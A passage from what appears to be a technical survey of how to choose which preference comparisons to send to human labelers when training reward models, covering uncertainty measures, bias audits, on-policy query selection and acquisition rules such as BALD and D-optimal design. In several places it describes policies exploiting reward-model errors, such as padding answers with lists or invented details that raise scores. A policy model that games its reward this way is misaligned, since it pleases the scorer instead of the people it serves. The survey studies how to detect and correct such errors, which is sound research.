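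The sum includes both responses from every training comparison. The distance is small if the labeled data contains many responses that point in the same direction as x′ and large if it contains few. The formula has the same form as the one for a Bayesian linear head, except that the Bayesian formula sums over the differences between paired responses.

Suppose an embedding has two features, a constant 1 and the number of bulleted lists in the answer. People have judged 100 comparisons, 92 between two answers without lists and eight between two answers with one list each. With λ = 1, the distance is 0.07 for a new answer with no lists, 0.24 with one list and 1.24 with five. A policy that fills its answers with lists would therefore trigger a warning even if every ensemble member gave those answers a high score.

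The same example shows why a team should also measure distance for whole comparisons. A plain answer and an answer with one list both look fairly familiar, but nobody compared one with the other, so the labels contain no information about whether people like lists. The difference between the two answers has a distance of 1 under the Bayesian formula, the same as before any labeling.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error in a reward model's score is with high probability at most a multiple of the distance plus a constant. This is only an upper limit, so the score of a distant response may have no error.

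They tested the signal with a simulated labeler built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version. During policy training, the distance rose along with the gap between the two models' scores. The spread of scores across three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with a similar total size, tracked the gap less closely on summaries, and adding two more models did not help.

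Some of this advantage may come from the size of the reward models, since Zhang and colleagues think the smaller ones had learned the preferences less well. Distance and error also tend to grow during training, so a correlation between them over time is weaker evidence than a correlation among responses from the same point in training. And because the simulated labeler belonged to the same model family as the reward model, the test could not count errors they shared.

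*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found a related pattern with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the center of a cluster relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. The cluster consisted of responses from the initial policy, before reinforcement learning. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model lay much farther out than ordinary responses from a trained policy. The initial policy's responses are a sensible reference for detecting a policy that has drifted, but the labeled comparisons are a better reference for choosing what to label, because a response can be typical of the initial policy and still unlike anything people have judged.

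### Searching for biases by name

A distance doesn't show what is unusual about a response, but a simple count sometimes does. Eisenstein and colleagues used a text-matching rule to find the growth in lists. A team could run such a count without an ensemble, but it would first have to think of counting lists.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate the search for features to check. They call a feature a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but makes a trusted judge less likely to choose the response. To test a feature, they ask a language model to rewrite a response twice, once with the feature and once without it, changing as little else as possible.

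A language model first reads sampled responses and their scores, then proposes features that might explain high scores. The researchers test each proposal and ask for variations on the most promising ones, repeating this for several rounds. They then retest the remaining features on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies so that the result doesn't depend on one rewriter's habits.

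Wang and colleagues audited a reward model from the Skywork series that topped the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. They found 17 candidate biases across 20 prompt topics, and ten of these were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final test.

The researchers were most surprised that the reward model preferred triple spaces between words in answers about politics. Their search had started with spelling errors because one sampled response contained a typo. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spacing raised it. Adding invented details to answers about events that never happened also raised the score, by 2.52 points on average. That gap corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that the version with invented details is preferred, but the judge chose it only 16% of the time.

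Biases like these could easily affect every member of a head ensemble that starts from a Skywork reward model, because the heads all share its features. The better head ensembles in *RewardUQ* started from Skywork models built on Qwen3. Wang and colleagues audited a version built on Llama, so we don't know whether this particular bias carries over.

The audit misses some biases too. The reward model favored lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so an audit that averages over all prompts could overlook a bias that is strong for only some of them. The researchers also planted artificial biases to see which ones the language model would propose. It often found the right feature even when noise in the scores hid most of the effect, but it did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the feature. Labeled data is also least likely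 to cover rare features.

The trusted judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself a language model, so the audit cannot find errors that the judge shares with the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) relies on human preferences instead. For each reward model, it samples 50 pairs and generates explanations of the scores. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model's choice contradicts the human one and editing the responses in both directions changes the scores as the explanation predicts. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model as its own adversary to find weak spots, without a list of features prepared in advance.

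These audits are useful for targeting because each test is already a comparison that can be shown to a person as is. If two responses differ only in spacing, the person's choice between them reflects their view of the spacing and little else.

### Training heads to disagree on purpose

Lee and colleagues observe that a plain ensemble covers too few of the functions that fit the data. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand can succeed by recognizing either the animal or the background. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which it should use. Their method, DivDis, first finds a classifier of each kind and then asks for that label.

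The network has one shared body and several heads. Every head learns to predict the labels in the training data. On a separate set of unlabeled examples, the heads also receive a penalty based on the mutual information between their predictions, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's:

penalty = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)p(ŷ₂) )

The penalty, mutual information, compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the two heads were independent. A simpler rule that rewarded disagreement could be satisfied by a head that reversed every prediction of the other, even though both would still be using the same feature. With balanced predictions, mutual information is one bit whether the two heads always agree or always disagree. It falls to zero only if neither prediction helps to guess the other, as when one head uses the animal and the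 other uses the background. An optional second penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to everything.

The method then ranks the unlabeled examples by how much the heads disagree, asks people to label the top few, and keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, so a classifier that relied on the background would do badly. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Using labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, because labels can't select the right function if no member has learned it. In the tests with perfectly misleading training data, DivDis with four new labels beat two fine-tuning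 methods that used 128.

The result depends on the unlabeled data. The training set contained no waterbirds over land, but the unlabeled set did, so the heads could disagree on those images. If the bird and the background had matched there as well, the penalty could not have separated the two. Gains were smaller on the standard version of CelebA, a benchmark of face photographs in which the misleading correlation is only partial. DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, while JTT, a competing method, reached 81.1% when tuned on worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

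If length and accuracy always coincide in a reward model's training answers, the unlabeled pool would need some pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one. One head could then learn length and another accuracy, and a person's preference would decide between them. A policy whose long answers are always its accurate ones would produce no such pairs. Responses also differ in far more ways than bird photographs do, so two heads might differ on tone or formatting while both miss accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers but not on preference comparisons.

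### False alarms

A response far from the labeled data may still get the right score, as often happened in *Generalization Analogies*. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that a policy should move away from its starting point when there is good reason to expect a better result, so a rule that treated every unfamiliar response as an error would flag improvements.

Disagreement also causes false alarms, because ensemble members can differ widely while their errors cancel in the average. Audits can raise false alarms too. Wang and colleagues note that a rewritten response may differ in more than the intended feature, and that a policy may never produce some of the features that a reward model overrates. For example, a policy is unlikely to put triple spaces between words unless training leads it to.

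The harm from a false alarm depends on what developers do next. If they lower the reward for every distant response during policy training, they may prevent the policy from finding better answers. If they only send the response to a person, they pay for one label, which still confirms the score in a region nobody had checked.

A team can test whether choosing pairs far from the training data helps find errors before spending much on it. It could label 100 randomly chosen distant pairs and 100 near ones, then count how many the reward model ranks wrongly in each group. If the model makes 30 mistakes on the distant pairs and 28 on the near ones, distance is not helping. If it makes 45 and 28, a label on a distant pair is about 1.6 times as likely to correct a mistake as a label on a near one.

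## Producing comparisons outside the existing data

Disagreement, distance and audits help rank comparisons, but a selection rule can pick only from the available candidates. These can come from recorded behavior, fresh samples of the current policy, or an algorithm that constructs inputs whose labels would be informative.

### Recorded behavior

A fixed pool of recorded behavior is the easiest source of comparisons. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) cuts logs of simulated agents into short segments. Even 1,000 segments yield 499,500 possible pairs. The paper's algorithm draws random pairs and requests a preference on the one where an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. An offline reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy from the same logs. No stage requires running an untested agent, which is an advantage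 with a physical robot.

Many standard collections of logs were useless for comparing reward models, because policies trained on them with a reward of zero everywhere often did about as well as policies trained with the true reward. The algorithms largely copied the behavior in the logs. Shin and colleagues concentrated on five tasks where a trivial reward clearly hurt. Choosing queries by disagreement produced better policies than random choice on four of them. In one of the four, a medium-sized maze, the policies scored 86.4 against 71.6, on a scale where 100 is the result of training with the true reward. Random choice did better on the fifth task, merging traffic, by 110.1 to 89.0. Each figure averages only three runs, and a simulated labeler answered the queries.

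A fixed pool of logged segments can teach behavior that nobody recorded. In one test, the logs contained only trips between random points in an open room, but a person's preferences between segments taught the agent to circle the room counterclockwise. No segment showed a full circle, but the policy joined pieces of different trips to make one.

The same trick is harder with text, because people can't usefully compare answers to two different prompts. A log with two answers per prompt has only one usable pair per prompt. If the longer answer is always the accurate one, rearranging the answers can't separate length from accuracy.

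### Informative queries that don't help the policy

Recorded behavior also goes out of date. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a label can improve the reward model overall without helping the current policy. They give the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer teaches it not to harm people, which is sound advice but doesn't help it grasp a block.

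This problem affects algorithms that store all past experience in a replay buffer and draw queries from all of it, such as PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning control tasks from preferences. Hu and colleagues found that the segments PEBBLE selected were improbable under the current policy. In a small navigation task limited to eight comparisons, both random selection and selection by disagreement tended to pick segments from places the current policy didn't visit.

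An alternative, QPA, uses a single reward model and picks queries at random from the most recent trajectories (the sequences of situations and actions in each run), usually the last ten. On a simulated two-legged walker with 100 comparisons, QPA reached an average score of 803, while PEBBLE, which chose queries by disagreement among three reward models, reached 389. Training on the true reward reached 949.

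QPA also turns each label into many training examples and changes how the policy reuses old experience, so the choice of queries doesn't account for the whole gap. Changing only where PEBBLE's queries come from still improved it considerably on three tasks. Other gaps between QPA and PEBBLE were smaller. On a door-opening task with 3,000 comparisons, for example, QPA succeeded 84% of the time and PEBBLE 80%, with large variation between runs.

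Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer, hoping to find regions of high reward. This made performance worse on the locomotion tasks they tested.

They offer a bound to explain why recent behavior matters so much. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the situations and actions that the current policy visits, γ the discount on each later step's reward, and α the average error in computing long-term values from the learned reward. The average error in the estimated long-term value of the policy's actions is then at most

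ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 over the places the policy visits contributes up to 1 to the value error. Reward errors elsewhere don't affect it.

However, the bound covers only the current policy. Training changes the policy, and an error in a region the policy hasn't reached starts to matter once it gets there. The argument therefore supports asking about recent behavior often, but it doesn't show that errors elsewhere are harmless.

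Misalignment also probably doesn't explain why Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks. Hu and colleagues note that algorithms like Christiano's, which learn from fresh behavior, already draw their queries from the current policy.

### DUO: relevant, uncertain and varied queries

QPA ignores uncertainty altogether. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO* (2025), bring it back, but only among queries that are relevant to the current policy. DUO stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy", and the method applies three filters:

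1. **On-policy.** For each stored trajectory, DUO adds up the log probabilities that the current policy gives to the actions. It samples trajectories in proportion to how far they are above the average and never samples those below it.
2. **Uncertain.** It cuts the sampled trajectories into segments, pairs them at random, and discards every pair on which all three reward models pick the same winner. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
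3. **Diverse.** It describes each pair by the step-by-step differences in predicted reward, groups similar pairs with k-means clustering, and sends people only the pair closest to the center of each group.

The first filter measures a trajectory's relevance by its probability under the current policy, whereas QPA's uses its age. An old trajectory can still qualify if the current policy would behave the same way.

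Feng and colleagues tested DUO against five other methods, including QPA and PEBBLE, on seven simulated control tasks with a simulated labeler. DUO performed best on five of the tasks and slightly worse than QPA on making a cheetah run. On opening a door, all the methods reached similar final performance, but DUO needed only about 2,760 comparisons while the others used almost their whole budget. Removing any of DUO's three filters made the results worse.

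Part of DUO's advantage comes from continuing to ask questions later in training. Its clustering filter discards near-duplicates, so it uses its query budget more slowly. Spreading the other methods' queries over a longer period improved their performance on a four-legged walking task, though DUO still did better.

The user study had only one participant, who already knew the task. They answered 150 comparisons for each of two methods, trying to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO did this in all ten evaluations, and the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up.

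The second filter has a drawback that these tests don't measure. DUO discards every pair on which the reward models agree, so it misses any errors they share. If every reward model overrated lists and the policy had learned to produce them, DUO would never query people about whether they prefer a list, while QPA's random selection sometimes would.

The clustering step may have a similar weakness, because it treats two pairs as duplicates if their predicted rewards are similar, and a feature that the reward models don't use doesn't affect those predictions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their representation may miss some features of trajectories, but they expect it to capture what matters for learning the reward.

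### Sampling from a language model

With language models, teams usually get on-policy candidates by sampling several responses to the same prompt, then choose a pair from them. Sixteen responses give 120 possible pairs. Generating a response costs much less than paying someone to compare two, so a team can afford many more candidates than labels.

The responses still have to differ in a way that matters. Suppose the policy writes a short, correct answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise writes long ones. About one in 600 sets of sixteen samples will include the short answer. If the probability rises to one in 100, about 15% of sets will.

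Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this reliance on chance passive exploration. An exploration bonus instead adds a term to the training objective that makes the policy more likely to produce responses people have rarely compared. XPO, a 2024 method, adds an implicit bonus to DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier bonuses depend on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from limited past data. With a poor estimate, the policy may give up too early on a kind of response that got a few bad labels.

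DEPO uses the comparisons collected so far to compute a bonus for each pair of responses. The bonus is the uncertainty that a Bayesian linear head would give the pair, multiplied by a scaling factor. DEPO adds the bonus to the policy's predicted advantage for a response, then converts the sum to a probability of winning. The policy therefore scores higher under the objective if it produces responses with a large bonus.

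In practice, the push toward new responses is less direct. Computing the objective exactly would require sampling from the policy repeatedly, so Zhang and colleagues compute it on responses the policy has already produced. The bonus then affects only how strongly training raises the probability of those responses, and new kinds of response appear only if this effect generalizes to them.

The bonus is also small. With the default settings, it is about 0.02 for a typical pair, which would raise a predicted 50% chance of winning to 50.5%. For a pair with ten times the typical uncertainty, it would raise that chance to about 55%.

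The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the model started at 10.2 and reached 41.6 with DEPO, 38.2 with XPO and 36.1 with DPO alone. POPO, which uses DEPO's objective without the uncertainty term, reached 40.1, so the term added about 1.4 points. On held-out prompts similar to the training prompts, the four methods' win rates ranged only from 72.5% to 74.1%.

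Zhang and colleagues also compared sampling both responses from the current policy with sampling one from the previous round's policy and one from the original model. The mixed pairs keep the responses varied but can make the comparison too easy. By the third round, the average reward was 0.21 with both responses from the current policy and −2.63 with the mixed pairs, though the win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

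These results agree with Hu and colleagues' finding that queries should match the current policy. However, the same reward model was used to generate every preference and to compute the win rates and average rewards. The experiments don't show whether people could answer the comparisons reliably, or whether a bonus would lead the policy to responses that exploit the labeler's errors.

### Constructing queries from scratch

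An algorithm can also search directly for an informative input. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues did this in a 2017 robotics paper, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-designed features and used a model of how the environment responds to actions. Their algorithm optimizes two trajectories so that a person's choice between them reveals as much as possible about the weights.

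Suppose the features are a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and we don't know how people weigh them. An algorithm of this kind could construct a faster trajectory that passes close to another car and a slower one that keeps its distance, even if no driver has ever driven either. This works if engineers can list the right features in advance, which is much harder for images or text.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, replaced the hand-designed features with neural networks. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model on recorded behavior, so that it can produce plausible situations and predict what follows from an action. It then searches for trajectories τ that maximize

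J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The term p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic the result has to be. J is what the search is looking for. ReQueST runs a separate search for each of four objectives:

- disagreement among four reward models
- high predicted reward, to find behavior that the reward model overrates
- low predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe behavior
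- distance from the trajectories that people have already labeled

The second objective, searching for high predicted reward, can find errors that all the reward models share. In a navigation task, the first demonstrations showed the agent moving up and to the right toward a goal. The reward model extrapolated that moving farther in that direction, past the goal, was also good. The search proposed positions in the far corner, the simulated user labeled them neutral, and those labels corrected the reward model before anyone deployed the agent.

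ReQueST's simulated users label each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of giving preference comparisons. Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons would also work in principle.

#### Results on shifted starting states

To test generalization in the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues started the agent in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during testing, with a trap between it and the goal. One baseline labeled behavior from a policy that maximized the current learned reward, and another labeled random actions. Neither succeeded from the new starting point, and their agents fell into the trap about 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

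The setup strongly favored ReQueST. With the baselines, only places the agent reached from its usual start could be labeled, and these almost never included the trap. With ReQueST, any position on the map could be labeled, because the researchers removed the limit on realism by setting λ to zero. They describe this choice as a sanity check.

A second experiment used handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test environment. ReQueST again did much better than a baseline that labeled only images from the training environment, but its generative model was trained on unlabeled images of all ten digits. A generative model trained without any 3s would probably struggle to produce one for labeling.

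When Reddy and colleagues removed the shift from these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Without the shift, it was more useful to label real behavior from the training environment.

Comparing ReQueST with random samples from the same generative model separates the value of the search from the value of the model. In the digit and navigation tasks, the search needed fewer labels than random sampling, but random samples could also reach the unfamiliar inputs. In a car-racing game with no change in starting states, the search gave clearly better results, and removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance the most. The car rarely left the road by itself, so the reward model's training data contained few unsafe examples unless ReQueST constructed them.

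#### Realistic or informative

The best value of λ depended on the task. Navigation needed λ = 0, and an intermediate value worked best for the digits. In car racing, queries had to follow the learned model of the game exactly. When the search could construct the car's path more freely, it produced trajectories that people couldn't understand, even with a large λ. The fix was to start each trajectory from a real situation and restrict how the search could change what happened next.

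Unreadable queries mattered less here than they would with people, because the simulated users could answer every query correctly. A person who can't tell what a clip shows will guess or skip it, and a guess gives the reward model a misleading label in a region with few other labels to correct it. The same could happen with text, where a search that optimized a response only for high predicted reward might find something like the triple spaces in the audit by Wang and colleagues, or a string of words that no policy would write.

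### Relevance now and coverage later

Hu and colleagues found that querying behavior beyond the current policy's wastes labels, while Reddy and colleagues found that it fixes the reward model. The two groups tested different things. Hu and colleagues trained and evaluated the policy in the same environment, and when Reddy and colleagues did the same, ReQueST's advantage on the digit and navigation tasks disappeared. Hu's extra queries also came from old behavior, so we can't tell from them whether well-constructed queries would have hurt.

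On-policy candidates make sense if the policy will be used on inputs like those it trains on and the team can keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Constructed queries are more useful if conditions will change after the last label, or if some mistakes are too dangerous to let the policy make first. A team that uses both has to divide its budget, and the best split depends on how much conditions will change, which the team may not know in advance.

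With a language model, part of the conflict goes away because the prompt serves as the starting state. Developers can write prompts that the training data lacks, such as a long contract in two languages, and sample responses from the current policy. These responses are relevant to the policy and usually readable, and the comparison still covers a new situation. New prompts don't help with responses that the policy almost never writes to any prompt. To get those, a team would need an exploration bonus, a constructed response or an adversary that searches for the reward model's mistakes.

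## Choosing which comparisons to send to people

A team that samples sixteen responses to each of 1,000 prompts has 120,000 possible comparisons, and may have the budget for only 2,000 labels. An acquisition rule is the formula used to score the candidates and choose which ones people see. The simplest rules use only the reward models' predictions. Others also use the features of the responses, the other pairs in the batch, or the policies that the reward model would produce.

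### Three pairs and four reward models

Suppose an ensemble has four members, and each predicts the probability that a person prefers the first response in a pair. On pair A, all four predict 0.5. On pair B, two predict 0.05 and two predict 0.95. On pair C, all four predict 0.9, but people would almost always choose the second response.

Least-confident selection picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 0.5. It needs only one reward model, but it ranks A and B equally, so it can use labels on pairs like the two poems that divide readers.

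Vote splitting counts how many members favor each response. If a share p of them favors the first, the score is p(1 − p), which is the variance of a randomly chosen member's vote. Pair B scores 0.25, the maximum, and pair C scores 0. Pair A's score depends on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls. If its predictions were 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, it would also score 0.25, although the members hardly differ.

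The variance of the predicted probabilities avoids this problem because it depends on the size of the differences. Each prediction for B is 0.45 away from the average, so the variance is 0.45², or about 0.20. The slightly uneven version of A would have a variance of 0.0001.

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about which member is right. It uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

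H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50% prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain one has 0. The information gain is then

H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

On B, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. Both entropies are 1 bit on A and 0.47 bits on C, so the gain is 0 for each of those pairs. Researchers often call this rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

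We can check the figure for B by updating the ensemble directly. If each member starts with a 25% chance of being right, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which member is right. If a person picks the first response, Bayes' rule raises the two members that predicted 0.95 to 47.5% each and lowers the other two to 2.5% each. That leaves 1.29 bits of uncertainty, so the answer provided 0.71 bits of information. On A, every member gave the answer the same probability, so the update changes nothing.

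| Rule | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the average from 0.5 (smallest first) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Vote split | 0 to 0.25, depending on rounding | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance of probabilities | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Variance and information gain can rank pairs differently when predictions are close to 0 or 1. If two ensemble members predict 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.010 and the information gain is 0.029 bits. If they predict 0.001 and 0.1, the variance is only 0.002 but the gain is 0.048 bits, because the unlikely outcome would strongly favor the second member. Information gain is more principled but does not always work better. Shin and colleagues tried vote splitting and information gain with both ensembles and dropout, and vote splitting with an ensemble did best.

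Thompson sampling chooses at random instead of by a score. It draws one member and treats that member's scores as correct. To form a comparison, double Thompson sampling takes the response that the drawn member scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* used this method. If the two responses in pair B were the only candidates, two different members drawn at random would disagree about which is better two times out of three, while with pair C they would never disagree. The method also tends to skip pairs of poor responses, however much the members disagree about which is worse, because no member scores either response highest.

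### Why these rules miss pair C

Pair C would be the most useful of the three to label. If a person picks the second response, the training penalty on C is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for either answer on A, so retraining would change all four members. The information gain is still 0, because the formula assumes that one of the four members is right. All four gave the surprising answer the same probability, 0.1, so that answer doesn't favor any of them.

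Every disagreement-based rule gives C the lowest possible score, and least-confident selection ranks it last. Finding this error, or any other that the whole ensemble shares, requires labeling some pairs where the members agree. If 3% of the confident predictions are wrong, labeling 100 randomly chosen confident pairs would reveal about three errors.

### Fisher information and D-optimal designs

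Statisticians have long studied how to choose experiments that pin down a model's parameters. Their methods apply directly if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features, w the weights, and p the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response. Let y be 1 if the person picks it and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

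y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its first derivative with respect to w is (y − p)z, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The second derivative does not contain y, so a team can work out how much a comparison would constrain the weights before anyone answers it. Adding these terms over all the comparisons, with the sign reversed, gives the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ

With enough labels, the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately F⁻¹. The probability p depends on the true weights, which nobody knows, so researchers use the current reward model's prediction of p.

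A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of F as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)zᵀF⁻¹z

The term zᵀF⁻¹z is the squared uncertainty that a Bayesian linear head assigns to the pair, if the head keeps the p(1 − p) weights. A pair therefore scores high when the existing labels provide little information about the features on which its responses differ and p is not close to 0 or 1. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a 50% prediction, 0.09 for 90% and about 0.01 for 99%.

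In the earlier example of 100 comparisons where the chosen answer was one unit longer and one unit more accurate, the determinant is 201 with λ = 1 and the p(1 − p) factor left out for simplicity. Another comparison of the same kind raises it to 203, while a comparison between a longer answer and a more accurate one instead raises it to 603. A second comparison of this new kind raises it further to 1,005, which is a smaller proportional gain, so the rule gives repeats less and less priority.

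Unlike the disagreement rules, a D-optimal design can pick pair C. The factor of 0.09 lowers C's score, but C could still score well if its responses differ in a way that few labeled pairs do. If C resembles the labeled pairs, the design will skip it too.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal selection to the last hidden layer of a small reward network that took a language model's embeddings as input. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, picked between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000, and retrained the network. Open reward models labeled the comparisons. They compared eight selection methods across two datasets and three language models, and measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection and a version that also accounts for earlier labels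 outperformed the other methods and varied less between runs.

Choosing the best batch exactly would mean checking too many subsets. Shen and colleagues instead calculate how fast the determinant for the whole candidate pool would fall if each pair's weight were reduced, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores each pair against the pool rather than the rest of the batch, so two nearly identical pairs can both be selected.

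The approach also needs a well-trained embedding model, which Shen and colleagues list as a limitation. They suspect the approach works because reward is already close to a linear function of the embeddings.

### Why batches fill up with near-duplicates

The ensemble rules score each pair as if the reward model will be retrained before the next pair is chosen. But labeling teams work in batches, so a batch taken from the top of the ranking often contains many versions of the same question.

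Suppose the pool has ten copies of pair B, each scoring 0.71 bits. The scores add up to 7.1 bits, but all ten copies split the ensemble into the same two halves, so together they can supply at most 1 bit. The first answer supplies 0.71 bits, and the second adds only 0.17. If the second query were instead a pair on which members 1 and 3 disagreed with members 2 and 4, it would add the full 0.71.

BatchBALD, a 2019 method, deals with this by calculating the information gain of the whole batch at once. This takes a lot of computing, even in approximate versions, because a batch of n comparisons has 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. In tests by Shen and colleagues, BatchBALD also did worse than D-optimal selection.

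Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, add a cheaper term that favors prompts unlike those already chosen. Their method, BAL-PM, scores each candidate as

information gain + β(log D − ψ(n + 1)/d)

D is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its kth nearest neighbor in the dataset, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and n is the number of already selected prompts within a distance of D/2 from it. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets the weight of the whole term. Together, log D and ψ estimate how much a new prompt would increase the entropy of the selected prompts, or how widely they are spread across the embedding space. A prompt from a sparse region starts with a high score, which falls as the method selects its neighbors. BAL-PM updates only the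 counts after each pick, so building a batch takes little computation.

Melo and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries that people had already labeled. The pool held about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so repeats were easy to pick. Selecting batches by information gain alone left only about 70% of the prompts in each batch distinct, while BAL-PM kept nearly all of them distinct for most of training. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news summaries, which it had not trained on. It also did better than methods that sample pairs at random with higher odds for high-scoring pairs, another common way to avoid duplicates.

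The results may also help explain why Gleave and Irving failed to beat random selection on the same kind of data. Melo and colleagues also failed to beat it on Reddit when they used information gain alone, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They succeeded after adding the prompt term, which suggests that redundant batches were part of the problem, perhaps along with the similarity of the ensemble members.

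Comparisons on different prompts can still test the same preference. Fifty prompts on fifty subjects, each with a long wrong answer and a short correct one, would mostly test whether people prefer length or accuracy, yet the prompt term would treat them as varied. The term also depends on the language model's embeddings, and Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if their embeddings are scattered across the space.

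### Comparing answers to different prompts

A comparison can also pair responses to different prompts, which greatly enlarges the pool. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts give 22,500 pairs within prompts and more than 12 million in total. Shen and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons improved label efficiency in most cases for every selection method, with the largest gains for least-confident selection. The wider choice may help because responses to different prompts differ in more ways.

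However, the answers in this experiment came from reward models, which give every response a number and can therefore compare any two. People would have to decide whether a good soup recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of inflation, and it is not clear what "better" means there. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a single scale of quality across prompts. They point out that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should leave the answers comparable. Near-identical prompts therefore seem the safest place to try the method with people.

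### Asking only what would change the policy

All of these rules are meant to improve the reward model in general. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues instead choose queries that help decide between policies. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can move only four steps, and only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the person's opinion of those two foods can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, while a method that tries to learn every reward would ask about all four.

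The algorithm, IDRL, works as follows:

1. It draws several reward functions from the current distribution and finds a good policy for each. This is Thompson sampling applied to policies.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.

A policy's total reward is the sum of each situation's reward times how often the policy visits it, so uncertainty about these rewards directly determines uncertainty about the difference in total reward between two policies. Lindner and colleagues target this difference rather than which policy is best, because it matters little which of two almost equally good policies is chosen.

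The tests of IDRL used simulated answers. In one task, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the queries were ratings of short clips. After 20 queries, the learned policy fell short of the best one by 2.4 points with IDRL, 11.8 with random queries and 13.3 with queries that maximized information about the reward. The errors in IDRL's reward model were in places that didn't affect the policy, though the model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

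On standard simulated locomotion tasks with 1,400 comparisons, IDRL did better on average but worse than random selection on a few tasks. Each run also took about 80 hours of computing, compared with 20 for the alternatives, because IDRL had to keep training three extra policies. Training several candidate policies would take much more computing with a language model.

This rule makes explicit the choice between asking what is relevant now and covering what may matter later. Lindner and colleagues say that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalizes, because it is designed for a single environment. For example, a question about cherries is wasted if the robot will always pass one, but it becomes useful if somebody later moves the robot to another room.

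### What theory guarantees

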